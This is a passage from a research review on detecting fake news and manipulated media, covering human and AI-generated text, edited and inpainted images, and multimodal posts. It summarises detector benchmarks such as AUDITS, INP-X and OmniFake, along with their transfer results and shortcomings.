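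Schlippe and colleagues asked 89 people to rate GPT-4o's South African fakes and the true articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The fakes averaged 3.37 and the true articles 3.27. With only ten articles of each kind, that difference means little, but the readers couldn't tell the two apart. South Africans rated both the true articles and the fakes higher than other readers did. The study included no human-written fakes, so a human writer who made the same changes might have fooled these readers just as easily.

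Style seems to be a poor guide, judging by the reasons readers gave. Participants from outside South Africa cited writing quality for 27 per cent of their wrong judgements and 22 per cent of their correct ones. They cited logic and plausibility for 12 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the correct ones. Judging plausibility did not help South African readers in the same way, and they relied more on what they knew about the topic.

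### Newer models

The comparisons of wording used GPT-3 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the words and features they identify may not apply to current models. The ratings by human readers cover a few later models and show no clear trend. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) used 918 ratings from the same platform, on a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine). GPT-4 scored 0.20, meaning that readers found its text much more human-like than that of a small Mistral model (0.44) or the newer GPT-4o (0.47). But in the larger set of ratings for *Can Humans Tell?*, all six models, including GPT-4, averaged between 0.44 and 0.55, so GPT-4's low score in the first study was probably due to the small sample.

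Software can still pick up differences that readers miss. For example, *Amplifying, Not Learning* found predictable wording in the output of 2025 commercial models. Fakes from a newer model could therefore fool nearly every reader and still contain enough signs of machine writing for a detector to use as a shortcut.

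## Edited photographs and AI-generated images

Images give a detector more evidence than text does, because a photograph carries marks of the camera that took it and the software that saved it. Changing part of the picture disturbs those marks. Traditional edits and generative models do this in different ways, and detectors trained on one have mostly worked poorly on the other. In the most direct test, a detector trained on traditional edits did little better than chance on AI-edited news photos, although one trained on both kinds did about as well as detectors that specialized in one.

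These detectors estimate whether or where someone altered a picture, and not whether it misleads anyone.

### Traces of traditional edits

Traditional photo edits are usually splicing, which pastes part of one picture into another; copy-move, which duplicates something within a single picture; or removal, which covers an object with matching texture.

All three kinds of edit disturb the camera noise. The pixels of a sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, which puts the same faint pattern on every picture the camera takes. An object pasted from another camera's picture has a different pattern. In a copy-move, the object comes from the same camera, but its noise is in the wrong place. Most cameras also record only one colour at each pixel and calculate the other two from neighbouring pixels. This leaves a regular pattern that a pasted object interrupts.

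JPEG compression leaves another trace. The format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each. If someone pastes in an object from another JPEG and saves the result, the object's old blocks usually don't line up with the new ones, so its compression history differs from that of its surroundings. The object's edges may also be too sharp or too smooth, and resizing or rotating it blurs its fine detail.

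Mahfoudi, Tajini and colleagues compared four hand-designed methods, each of which looks for one trace of editing, with four trained neural networks in *DEFACTO*. The hand-designed methods scored an F1 of 0.20 to 0.27 at marking the altered pixels. The best network, which combined colour and noise, scored 0.54.

All these traces involve a difference between the edited area and the rest of the picture, so a detector trained on traditional edits can learn to look for an area that doesn't match its surroundings.

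### Traces of inpainting and full generation

In inpainting, a user selects a region of a picture and a generative model fills it in. Many current tools do this by latent diffusion, which has three steps:

1. An encoder compresses the whole picture into a much smaller grid of numbers.
2. A diffusion model fills the selected part of the grid with random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt and the surroundings, until new content appears.
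3. A decoder turns the whole grid back into pixels.

The last step redraws the entire picture, including the parts that the user left alone. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain why this leaves a trace. They treat a photo x as meaningful content s plus sensor noise n:

x = s + n

The compressed grid z has too little room for the noise, which is random and unrelated to the content. If training rewards the decoder for a small squared error, its best output is the average of all the photos that could have produced the grid, written E[x | z]. The noise largely cancels out in that average. At high spatial frequencies ω, where noise makes up most of the signal, the redrawn picture therefore has less power than the original:

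S_redrawn(ω) ≤ S_original(ω)

The derivation is only approximate, because real decoders are trained on more than squared error, but measurements support it. Nebioglu and colleagues passed photos through the encoder and decoder without generating anything, and this reproduced 97.3 per cent of the change that inpainting causes in the background's frequency spectrum. The diffusion step added 1.6 per cent.

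The strength of the trace depends on the editing method. Across four methods, edited pictures were harder to detect when the background changed less. Stable Diffusion changed the background most, followed by SDXL, FLUX.1 and RePaint, an inpainter that works directly on pixels and leaves the background as it was.

A fully generated image has no authentic region to compare with the rest, so a detector has to recognise something about the image as a whole, such as unusual frequency patterns. In 2023, detectors trained on images from some generators worked fairly well on images from others available at the time. In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) added images from 14 generators to a detector's training data in order of release, and at each stage tested it on the generators not yet added. Once the training data included the first five generators,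 the AUROC was 0.98 or higher on most of the later ones.

Accuracy was less consistent. Before the detector had trained on images from the generator GLIDE, it rated every one of them as more likely to be fake than any real photo (an AUROC of 1), but its threshold for calling an image fake was too high, so it flagged only 15 per cent of them.

Epstein and colleagues also tried to teach a detector to find inpainted regions using only fully generated images, patches of which they pasted into real photos. The detector found some inpainted regions, but it needed examples of actual inpainting to find them accurately.

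### Training on one kind of edit and testing on the other

Localization means marking which pixels of a picture someone changed, rather than judging the whole picture. In *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization*, Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well a localization model called EVP transfers between traditional and diffusion edits. They trained it on traditional edits from the DEFACTO dataset, on diffusion edits from their own dataset, AUDITS, or on both, and tested each version on both kinds of edit.

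AUDITS has 530,640 images, including unaltered ones. Its edits come from 11 diffusion-based techniques, applied to news photos and to everyday photos from COCO, a widely used image collection. Most edits replace an object with another of the same type, such as one cat with another. In this test, all the AUDITS training images came from COCO.

The table gives the AUROC and then F1, both multiplied by 100. The AUROC here is calculated over single pixels instead of whole items, and 50 is chance. F1 depends partly on how much of each picture is fake, so F1 scores are best compared only within a row. "Familiar" techniques are those in the AUDITS training data, though every technique in AUDITS was new to the version trained on DEFACTO.

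| Tested on | Trained on DEFACTO | Trained on AUDITS | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Traditional edits* | | | |
| CASIAv1, copy-move | 63.5 / 18.1 | 67.1 / 20.9 | 67.9 / 20.3 |
| CASIAv1, splicing | 87.0 / 51.3 | 82.2 / 40.3 | 86.9 / 47.6 |
| CASIAv2, copy-move | 67.8 / 16.4 | 56.8 / 12.8 | 65.3 / 15.1 |
| CASIAv2, splicing | 76.0 / 39.5 | 54.3 / 25.3 | 72.8 / 35.0 |
| DEFACTO, copy-move | 88.7 / 22.9 | 53.1 / 4.9 | 85.3 / 18.0 |
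| DEFACTO, splicing | 97.1 / 67.5 | 65.6 / 9.5 | 96.0 / 93.7 |
| *Diffusion edits* | | | |
| AUDITS news photos, familiar techniques | 55.4 / 29.3 | 74.4 / 54.2 | 72.6 / 50.6 |
| AUDITS news photos, new techniques | 55.4 / 29.5 | 64.6 / 45.5 | 65.0 / 44.4 |
| AUDITS everyday photos, familiar techniques | 68.7 / 28.2 | 85.8 / 49.1 | 88.8 / 51.3 |
| AUDITS everyday photos, new techniques | 72.7 / 32.7 | 81.7 / 39.1 | 82.1 / 41.8 |

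The version trained on traditional edits could, at best, partly detect diffusion edits. On everyday photos, it had AUROCs of 68.7 and 72.7, clearly above chance (50) but 9 to 17 points below the version trained on diffusion edits. On news photos, its AUROC was only 55.4.

DEFACTO and the everyday half of AUDITS both use photos from COCO, so the main change on everyday photos was the editing technique. On news photos, the source of the pictures changed too, which also lowered the AUROC of the version trained on AUDITS by 11 to 17 points.

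In the reverse direction, the version trained on diffusion edits scored 53.1 on DEFACTO's copy-moves and 65.6 on its splices, more than 30 points below the version trained on DEFACTO. The two versions did about equally well on CASIAv1. The diffusion-trained version's scores on CASIAv2 are doubtful because Nichols and colleagues report the same four numbers for EVP trained on AUDITS's news photos, probably because of a copying mistake.

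As with text, performance fell more when detectors trained on AI-generated fakes were tested on human-made ones than the other way round. But image detectors trained on human-made fakes also did clearly worse on AI-generated ones, whereas Su, Cardie and Nakov's text detectors worked as well on ChatGPT's celebrity news as on human-written news.

Training on both kinds of image worked well. The combined version's AUROC was never more than 3.4 points below the better specialist's, and was slightly above it in four of the ten tests. Its F1 of 93.7 on DEFACTO's splices is probably an error, since the version trained only on DEFACTO had a higher AUROC but an F1 of 67.5.

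The AUROCs of 74.4 and 85.8 for the version trained on AUDITS are also problematic, because Nichols and colleagues elsewhere report the same F1 scores with AUROCs of 68.3 and 76.8, from a test that included unaltered photos. If the version trained on DEFACTO was evaluated on that test, its deficit on familiar techniques was about 13 and 8 points instead of 19 and 17. It would still score lower, but the evidence comes from a single model, so the exact sizes of these gaps shouldn't carry much weight.

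### Who made the "human-made" edits

A script, not a human forger, made DEFACTO's edits to COCO photos, following rules meant to keep the results plausible. It moved copied objects only horizontally or vertically, because random placement had produced people walking in the sky. For splices, it used objects that look much the same from any angle, such as sports balls. People then reviewed the results and kept the most realistic ones. If we call these fakes human-crafted, the term refers to the editing technique.

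This difference could affect how well a detector transfers. A detector might learn patterns specific to DEFACTO's script, such as how it smooths the edges of an object, while a person using an image editor would leave different patterns. CASIA is a better test in this respect because its images were edited by hand.

*IMD2020*, from the Czech research institute UTIA, comes closer to the fakes that people actually share. It has 2,010 manipulated images from the internet, each with the altered area marked by hand. Nichols and colleagues tested three localization models on it after training them on AUDITS. Their AUROC scores were between 41 and 54, so none did clearly better than guessing. There is no matching score for a model trained on traditional edits, and such a model might have done badly too.

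### Putting the original background back

The redrawn background gives detectors of AI-edited images a possible shortcut. If inpainting changes every pixel, a detector can recognise an inpainted image without finding the object the model generated.

Nebioglu and colleagues tested this with a method called Inpainting Exchange (INP-X). They took an inpainted picture and restored the original pixels outside the selected region. The generated object stayed the same, so a detector that recognised generated content should still have flagged the picture.

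They made 30,000 sets of three images, each with an original photo, its inpainted version and the INP-X version. Half of the selected regions covered less than about 4 per cent of the picture. They then ran existing detectors on the images:

| Detector | Accuracy, standard inpainting | Accuracy, INP-X |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
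| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |

In tests with equal numbers of real and altered pictures, the J of Corvi2023, a detector that relies on frequency patterns, fell from about 0.88 on standard inpainted pictures to 0.11 on INP-X ones. Nearly all of the loss came from missed fakes, since the detector caught 89 per cent of the standard fakes but only 11 per cent of the INP-X ones. B-Free did better because its creators designed it to avoid such biases, but its accuracy was only 56 per cent when the selected region covered at most a fifth of the picture.

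Nebioglu and colleagues then varied the background and the object separately. Corvi2023 flagged these shares of each kind of picture:

| Picture | Flagged as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Original photo | 1% |
| Original photo after encoding and decoding, with nothing generated | 91% |
| Redrawn background with the real object put back | 88% |
| Standard inpainting | 89% |
| Original background with the generated object (INP-X) | 11% |
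| Inpainting by RePaint, which keeps the original background | 10% |

Corvi2023's classifications depended almost entirely on the background. It classified encoded and decoded photos as fake, much as a text detector biased against machine writing classifies a model's paraphrases of true articles as fake.

Corvi2023 could also recognise some generated content. Given only the generated object, it was about 75 per cent accurate, whether the object came from a standard inpainted picture or an INP-X one. In a full INP-X picture, the much larger area of authentic background apparently outweighed the evidence from the object.

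Photoshop's Generative Fill and two popular open-source tools can already keep the original background in this way. On images edited with the tools' own settings, Corvi2023 and B-Free scored within 1 to 3 percentage points of their INP-X results. Someone using these tools could therefore evade the detectors without intending to.

### Learning the artefact or the content

Nebioglu and colleagues also trained new classifiers on each kind of picture. These are the results for CLIP and for EfficientNet, a smaller image classifier:

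| Model | Trained on | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, INP-X | AUROC, standard | AUROC, INP-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Standard inpainting | 0.984 | 0.598 | 0.998 | 0.825 |
| CLIP | INP-X | 0.688 | 0.753 | 0.831 | 0.890 |
| EfficientNet | Standard inpainting | 0.952 | 0.567 | 0.991 | 0.749 |
| EfficientNet | INP-X | 0.676 | 0.672 | 0.821 | 0.771 |

The models trained on standard inpainting scored above 0.95 when tested on standard inpainting but only 0.57 to 0.60 on INP-X, where guessing would score 0.5. The models trained on INP-X had an accuracy of 0.68 to 0.69 on standard inpainting.

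This is probably because a redrawn background is such an easy cue that a model trained on standard inpainting needs to learn little else. INP-X removes that cue, so a model has to learn from the generated region, which standard inpainting also contains. Fake-news detectors take the same kind of shortcut when only the fakes in their training data are machine-written. "Content" here means the generated pixels, not what the picture depicts, so even the models trained on INP-X learned nothing about whether the scene was real.

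The difference is smaller in AUROC. After training on standard inpainting, CLIP still rated an altered INP-X picture as more likely to be fake than a real one 82.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 83.1 per cent in the other direction. Much of its poor accuracy on INP-X therefore came from a threshold that no longer suited the pictures. EfficientNet's AUROCs differed more, at 0.749 on INP-X and 0.821 in the other direction.

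The models trained on INP-X may also have learned a new shortcut: detecting the seam between the generated object and the original background. Blurring the seam made no difference to the existing detectors, but they had never trained on INP-X pictures, so that result doesn't rule this out.

Training on an equal mix of the two kinds of picture raised accuracy on INP-X by 11.4 percentage points but lowered it on standard inpainting by 6.4 points. Even with the best mix, accuracy reached only 58.6 per cent on images from an inpainter that wasn't in the training data.

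This experiment doesn't test forward transfer, because both kinds of picture in it contain AI-generated regions. But it suggests that the outcome of such a test could depend on how the editing tool saves its output. An INP-X picture resembles a splice, in which an original photo surrounds a foreign region, while a fully redrawn picture may have less contrast for a localization model to detect.

Nichols and colleagues used the TGIF dataset, which has both spliced and fully regenerated versions of AI edits, to test a PSCC-Net model trained on AUDITS's news photos. When Stable Diffusion 2 made the edits, PSCC-Net's AUROC was 62.3 on the spliced versions and 50.0 on the regenerated ones. EVP, however, scored about 66 on both, so regenerating the whole picture doesn't affect every localization model.

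### From one AI editor to another

A detector trained on edits by one AI generator can fail on edits by another. Liang and Sheng (2026), in *Bridging the Micro-Macro Gap*, trained ten localization models on edits by Stable Diffusion 1.5, then tested them on that generator and four newer ones. F1 scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.81 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but from 0.08 to 0.24 on Flux.1, one of the newer generators. TruFor's score fell from 0.76 to 0.12.

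They also trained the same ten designs on traditional edits and tested them on four other collections of such edits. TruFor scored 0.82 on CASIAv1 but 0.34 on NIST16, a set from a US government forensics programme, so localization models can lose much of their accuracy on a new dataset even when no generative model is involved. The designs were trained separately on each kind of edit, so these results show that one design can learn either kind, but not that a model trained on one kind works on the other.

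With newer editors, a user can type an instruction such as "make the car red" without selecting a region, and the model determines which pixels to change. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 231,000 such edits for *LocateEdit-Bench* from four editors: Qwen-Image-Edit, Flux-Kontext, Step1X-Edit and BAGEL. They argue that these edits are harder to locate because there is no selection boundary to leave artefacts.

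Localization models trained on edits from all four editors did fairly well, with an average F1 between 0.76 and 0.87. The best was SegFormer, a general tool for dividing pictures into objects and areas rather than a specialised forensic model. When trained on a single editor, most models did worse on the other three, and BAGEL's edits were the hardest to locate.

That ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the answer key. An instruction-based editor doesn't output a record of which pixels it changed, so they had ChatGPT name the edited object and SAM3, another segmentation model, outline it. This test favors models that are good at outlining objects, even if they don't follow the exact boundary of the change.

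In *GAP-SAM*, Yan, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained nine localization models on the same 551,000 images, all made with one generator, FLUX.1. They tested the models on that dataset and five others. The table gives F1 scores for five of the models. Of the other datasets, UltraEdit was the hardest on average.

| Model | Same dataset | Average of five others | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSCC-Net | 84.3 | 56.8 | 31.4 |
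| TruFor | 86.8 | 63.2 | 49.0 |
| CoDE | 92.7 | 61.4 | 36.2 |
| MaskCLIP | 91.3 | 55.2 | 18.2 |
| GAP-SAM | 98.3 | 76.1 | 49.8 |

GAP-SAM, their own model, also uses the trace that the INP-X experiment exposed, but only as a general hint. It compares a picture with a copy passed through an encoder and decoder, and summarises the comparison in a set of numbers that carry no information about location. These numbers adjust the features from which SAM3 draws the mask. SAM3 averaged 68.5 on the five other datasets without this addition, so much of GAP-SAM's lead over the older models comes from being built on SAM3.

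Yan and colleagues also tried using the decoder's trace to train detectors. They replaced a region of a real photo with an encoded and decoded version of the same region, so that the trace was the only difference. After training on these pictures, CoDE scored an F1 of 41.0 on real FLUX.1 edits, compared with 92.7 after training on the real edits. The trace is enough for many detectors to flag a whole picture, but it is a poor substitute for generated regions in training.

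Researchers have also begun building benchmarks that cover several kinds of fake. *ForensicHub* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines 23 datasets and 42 models from four fields that have largely developed separately: the detection of manipulated faces, edited photographs, fully generated images and altered documents.

Du and colleagues trained five detectors of fully generated images on one collection of diffusion images and tested them on images from eight generators in another collection. The detectors generally did well on generators similar to those in the training data, such as ADM and GLIDE, but worse on Midjourney and Wukong.

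The benchmark's categories don't separate human-made fakes from AI-generated ones. Its edited photographs include traditional edits from CASIA and AI edits from CocoGlide and AutoSplice. Du and colleagues also record whether each dataset was made manually or automatically, but this doesn't identify the AI edits either, because they list Columbia's traditional splices as automatic and AutoSplice's AI edits as manual. To use the benchmark to measure how well detectors transfer between human-made and AI-generated fakes, researchers would have to regroup the datasets by editing technique.

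### Typical errors

Localization models often miss large edits. In AUDITS, where some edits cover more than 60 per cent of the picture, the models marked few of the changed pixels in large edits, though most of the pixels they marked had been changed. Nichols and colleagues attribute this to the models' general tendency to label pixels as authentic. When most of a picture is new, the models also have less authentic material to compare it with.

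Detectors that judge whole pictures have more trouble with small edits. In the INP-X experiment, accuracy rose with the size of the generated region, because a larger region leaves less original background. A platform that used only one type of detector would therefore miss some fakes in a predictable way.

Images from a new source also cause errors, even when the editing techniques are the same. MMFusion, another of the localization models, had an F1 of 75.0 on AUDITS's everyday photos after training on everyday photos, but only 56.7 after training on news photos. Its F1 on news photos fell from 82.6 to 70.9 when it was trained on everyday photos instead. Nichols and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat anything unfamiliar as a sign of editing, which would cause false alarms on untouched pictures from a new source. That is plausible, but missed edits can also lower F1. None of the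 four standard methods the team tried for making models more robust to new sources helped consistently.

These models are no better at detecting crude edits than realistic ones. Nichols and colleagues asked people whether the edited objects looked realistic, then compared the models' scores on the edits judged realistic and unrealistic. EVP's AUROC on news photos was 80.9 for the unrealistic edits and 80.7 for the realistic ones. Moderators may lose confidence in a detector that misses fakes they can spot themselves.

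The kind of edit also affects which errors are common. In Liang and Sheng's examples, models that rely on low-level artefacts often missed diffusion edits entirely because the generated areas closely matched their surroundings. On traditional edits with cluttered backgrounds, several recent models marked far too much of the picture as edited.

Compression and blurring make detection harder because they erase fine detail. On LocateEdit-Bench, slight blurring lowered PSCC-Net's average F1 from 75.5 to 50.3, but SegFormer's only from 87.0 to 83.3. Pictures on social media have often been resized and compressed several times, so scores on clean test images probably overstate how well the more sensitive models would do on them.

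A model may find the right area but draw the wrong outline. Yan and colleagues call this boundary adhesion. When they trained SAM3 on edited pictures in the ordinary way, it often found roughly the right place but extended or shrank the mask to fit a whole person or piece of furniture. SAM3 had already learned to outline objects, and in many training sets the edits follow object outlines. If someone changed only a patch of wall and part of the chair in front of it, the model might mark the whole chair and miss the wall.

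## Posts that combine text and images

In a post with a picture and a caption, either may be false, or the two may mislead only in combination. Human-made posts often pair a genuine photograph with a misleading caption, so a detector can look for a mismatch in meaning. For an AI-generated post, a model can produce a picture that fits the false caption, so any remaining clue is in the pixels or the wording. A detector that learned to look for mismatches from human-made posts could therefore miss AI-generated ones.

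Few experiments directly test whether detectors trained on human-made fakes work on AI-generated posts that combine text and images. In the closest one, six detectors lost 10 to 19 percentage points of accuracy when generated pictures replaced the photographs.

### Authentic pictures and matching captions

*The Paradigm Shift*, a survey by Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), separates two checks a detector can make on a post's content, whether someone generated or altered the picture and whether the picture and text agree. It adds a third check, on intent, because people can still arrange accurate material to mislead.

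To measure agreement, software turns the text and the picture into embeddings in a shared space and computes

D = 1 − sim(text, picture)

where sim is a similarity score. D is close to 0 when the two agree and rises as they diverge. Some invented examples show what each question can detect:

| Post | Authentic picture? | Do picture and caption match? |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a calm harbour, captioned as a hurricane | Yes | No |
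| Photo of an old hurricane, captioned as today's | Yes | Yes, except for the date |
| False story with an AI picture drawn to illustrate it | No | Yes |

The old hurricane photo passes both checks. A detector would have to trace where the photo first appeared to catch it, so one that only compares picture and caption will miss even some human-made fakes.

People seem to treat a mismatch between text and image as a sign of AI. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2025), 785 people judged whether a computer had generated various posts, and a mismatch was one of the main reasons they gave for saying yes. They did best on social media posts with both text and pictures. An unbiased rater with their sensitivity score on those posts would be right about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent on social media text alone. But mismatches are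 also typical of human-made posts that reuse an old photo, and a good generator can avoid them.

### Replacing the photograph with a generated picture

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Drifting Away from Truth*, started with 2,000 genuine and 2,000 out-of-context image-caption pairs from NewsCLIPpings. They used the image model FLUX.1 Redux to generate a similar version of each photograph and kept the human-written captions. Both true and false pairs received generated pictures, so a detector could not guess the label from whether a picture was generated.

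They tested three general vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, and three systems designed for multimodal misinformation (CMIE, SNIFFER and LEMMA):

| Detector | True pairs accepted, photos | True pairs accepted, generated | Fakes caught, photos | Fakes caught, generated | J, photos | J, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 36% | 91% | 93% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
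| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 54% | 88% | 91% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-VL | 91% | 63% | 56% | 65% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| CMIE | 94% | 73% | 88% | 72% | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| SNIFFER | 93% | 76% | 76% | 71% | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| LEMMA | 93% | 83% | 67% | 55% | 0.59 | 0.38 |

The general models caught slightly more fakes with generated pictures but rejected many more true pairs. The specialised systems caught fewer fakes and rejected more true pairs. SNIFFER's J fell by about a third. This result is the closest to forward transfer, because SNIFFER's developers fine-tuned it to detect out-of-context pairs.

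The detectors also received web evidence, including the titles of pages where the picture appeared. A newly generated picture has never appeared anywhere, so the search returns less relevant pages. For example, GPT-4o-mini accepted a true caption about a 27-year-old returning to Afghanistan when it came with the original photo, because the search results connected the photo to Prince Harry's military service. It rejected the same caption with the generated version because the caption didn't mention the helicopter shown.

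It's debatable whether such a rejection is a mistake. Three annotators reviewed a sample of the altered true pairs and judged that nearly all had kept their core meaning. But a generated picture of a soldier in a helicopter isn't a photograph of Prince Harry, and a news outlet that presented it as one would mislead its readers.

Li, Wu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write false stories and FLUX.1 to generate matching images. These fully generated fakes lowered the detectors' performance further. The researchers suggest that the detectors were more likely to classify the fakes as true because the text and images matched closely. Rewording true captions without changing the photo had little effect.

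Someone spreading a fake can also plant false pages for the detector to find. When the researchers added such pages to the search results for the generated pictures, LEMMA's accuracy fell from 69 to 42 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's from 64 to 45 per cent. SNIFFER's accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points.

### OmniFake

An obvious response is to train one detector on both kinds of fake. Li and colleagues built OmniFake for this in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media*. It has 98,592 image-text pairs in five classes:

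| Class | Pairs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 49,034 | Reddit posts from the Fakeddit collection, and news photos with captions from VisualNews |
| Human-crafted | 24,726 | Misleading Reddit posts from Fakeddit |
| Vision manipulation | 24,832 in the three AI classes together | Genuine posts with an AI-made or AI-edited picture |
| Text manipulation | | Genuine posts with AI-altered text |
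| Mixed manipulation | | Genuine posts with both changes |

The method for making an AI fake depended on the post:

- For pictures of people, software swapped a face or changed a person's expression, age, eyes or lips.
- For other pictures, a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, described the original and an image generator drew a new one from the description. Alternatively, an inpainting model changed the type, colour or another attribute of one object.
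- For text, the language model Qwen3 kept the names and rewrote everything else to mislead, or replaced two or three words or phrases, for example with their opposites.

OmniFake's labels mix whether a post is true with how it was made. The instructions to the detector define "real" as text and image that are both "entirely untampered and human-created". If a generator redraws a photo from an accurate description and the true caption stays the same, OmniFake labels the post fake, even if it doesn't mislead readers about the event. The dataset also contains no true posts with machine-written captions, so a detector can learn to treat machine-written text as fake, as it can with text datasets that lack true machine-written news.

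### How UMFDet works

Li and colleagues' detector, UMFDet, is based on Florence-2, a small vision-language model. It classifies a post in three steps:

1. The model encodes the picture, the headline and a question listing the five classes as one set of numbers.
2. A router gives a weight to each of three expert modules, one for real posts, one for human-crafted fakes and one for AI-synthesized fakes. It then picks the expert with the largest weight.
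3. The chosen expert, a small neural network, processes the numbers, and a decoder writes the name of one of the five classes.

Training minimises

L = L_Det + 0.05 × (L_EDR + L_CCA)

L_Det penalizes wrong answers. L_EDR is small when posts sent to the same expert have similar encodings and posts sent to different experts have very different encodings.

L_CCA makes use of the mismatches in human-crafted posts. Let s be the cosine similarity between the encodings of a post's picture and text, which ranges from −1 to 1. Then

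L_CCA = Σ (s − 1)² over real posts + Σ (s + 1)² over human-crafted posts

If s is 0.2, the penalty is 0.64 for a real post and 1.44 for a human-crafted one. Training therefore pulls picture and text together in real posts and pushes them apart in human-crafted ones. This penalty doesn't apply to AI-synthesized posts.

The target of −1 is an odd choice for mismatched pairs, because an unrelated picture and caption would normally have a similarity near 0. The penalty also applies to human-crafted posts in which the false caption fits the picture. L_CCA may therefore mainly teach the model to separate the two classes rather than to judge whether a picture matches its text. Adding L_CCA raised accuracy from 79.7 to 82.5 per cent, but Li and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from human-crafted posts.

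### Results on familiar and new posts

These are F1 scores on OmniFake for UMFDet and two earlier detectors, HAMMER and FKA-OWL. All three trained on both kinds of fake:

| Class | UMFDet | HAMMER | FKA-OWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 89.9 | 81.9 | 85.4 |
| Human-crafted | 86.9 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| Vision manipulation | 70.4 | 72.5 | 60.4 |
| Text manipulation | 66.5 | 51.7 | 30.2 |
| Mixed manipulation | 74.4 | 73.6 | 65.4 |

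UMFDet did much better on human-crafted posts than on any of the AI classes. Li and colleagues report an average F1 of 82.2 for UMFDet, but the mean of its five scores is 77.6. HAMMER's reported average of 70.8 equals the mean of its scores, so UMFDet's lead is about 7 points when both averages are calculated the same way, not the 11 points between the reported averages.

Some of the errors wouldn't matter to a platform that only wanted to find fakes. For example, UMFDet often labelled text manipulation as human-crafted, which gets the author wrong but still identifies the post as fake. If half the posts in the test set are real, as in the whole dataset, the scores imply that UMFDet flagged about 7 per cent of the real posts and 86 per cent of the fakes, a J of about 0.79. But people made all the real posts, so this J doesn't measure how often UMFDet would flag true posts made with AI.

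People found the five-class task hard too. Eight master's students judged a random sample of 600 posts and were right 40 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, but always answering "real" would score about 50 per cent if the sample had the same mix of classes as OmniFake. The students often confused human-crafted posts, text manipulation and mixed manipulation with one another. All three classes can contain misleading text, so telling them apart depends largely on who wrote the text and whether a model changed the picture.

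UMFDet did much worse on DGM4, a collection it was not trained on, which contains news posts with AI-edited faces and altered captions. It scored an F1 of 54.9 and an accuracy of 53.2 per cent. About two thirds of DGM4's items appear to be fake, so if the only possible labels were real and fake, labelling every item fake would have been more accurate.

UMFDet correctly classified 52 of 100 newly collected news items, compared with 48 for HAMMER and 47 for FKA-OWL. With so few items, these differences could easily be due to chance.

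### Did the detector learn the source?

All the human-crafted fakes in OmniFake come from Reddit, while the real posts come from both Reddit and news outlets. Photo captions by professional journalists read differently from Reddit titles, so a detector could label a post as real just because it reads like a news caption. The human-crafted class can't be evenly spread across sources, although Li and colleagues describe the real and fake samples that way.

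Reddit posts may contain a similar shortcut. Fakeddit labels posts largely by the subreddit (a themed forum) they appeared in, so a detector might learn the style of a forum known for misleading posts rather than what makes a post misleading.

A detector may also have a separate shortcut for the AI classes. Li and colleagues describe the face-swapping software as blending a face from the news photo into a celebrity portrait from another collection. The result would then look like a portrait, and a detector could learn to recognise portraits without finding any trace of the swap.

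Results on FineFake, a different collection of human-made fake news, fit the suspicion about sources. UMFDet, which was not trained on FineFake, recognised 72 per cent of the fakes but only 46 per cent of the true items, a J of about 0.18. It therefore lost most of its ability to judge human-crafted posts when the source changed, though new topics could also have caused part of the drop. Comparing UMFDet's false alarms on real Reddit posts with those on real news photos would be a simple check.

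Testing a detector on variants of its training posts is a common source of inflated scores. It is unlikely here because Li and colleagues put all versions of each original post, along with near-duplicates, in the same part of the data.

Most of the paper's experiments train detectors on OmniFake's human-crafted and AI-synthesized fakes together. UMFDet reached an accuracy of 83.1 per cent on DGM4, whose fakes are all AI-synthesized, but apparently after training on that collection. On PHEME, a collection of rumours written by people, its F1 was 74.3. Neither the main text nor the supplement reports a detector trained only on human-crafted fakes and tested on AI-synthesized ones, although OmniFake's data would allow that test.

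In *Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Learning from Synthetic Data with Multimodal LLMs*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) address the reverse question of whether detectors trained on synthetic posts work on real-world ones. They consider the answer unclear and propose training on synthetic examples chosen to resemble real-world data.

### Where the falsehood is

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFakeBench*, classify posts by which part is false instead of who made them. Their 11,000 pairs include human-made and machine-made examples of each kind:

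| Kind | Share | Made by people | Made with AI or other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| False text | 30% | Rumours from fact-checking sites; Wikipedia sentences that people altered | Rumours written by ChatGPT |
| False picture | 10% | 550 Photoshop edits from Reddit | 550 Midjourney pictures with a false detail added |
| Mismatch | 30% | Genuine photos with genuine captions from other stories | Pairs in which software edited the picture or text |
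| Real | 30% | News, Reddit and everyday photos with their captions | None |

The genuine photos with captions from other stories come from NewsCLIPpings, so they count as human-crafted fakes here. Some posts combine both kinds of fake, such as the altered Wikipedia sentences with generated illustrations.

Liu and colleagues tested models without training them on the benchmark. Their method, MMD-Agent, has a model check the text, then the picture, then whether the two agree, and it can look facts up in Wikipedia. It raised the F1 of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, from 51.0 to 61.6, and that of an open model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, from 25.7 to 49.9. With this method, the scores by kind were:

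| Model | Real | False text | False picture | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
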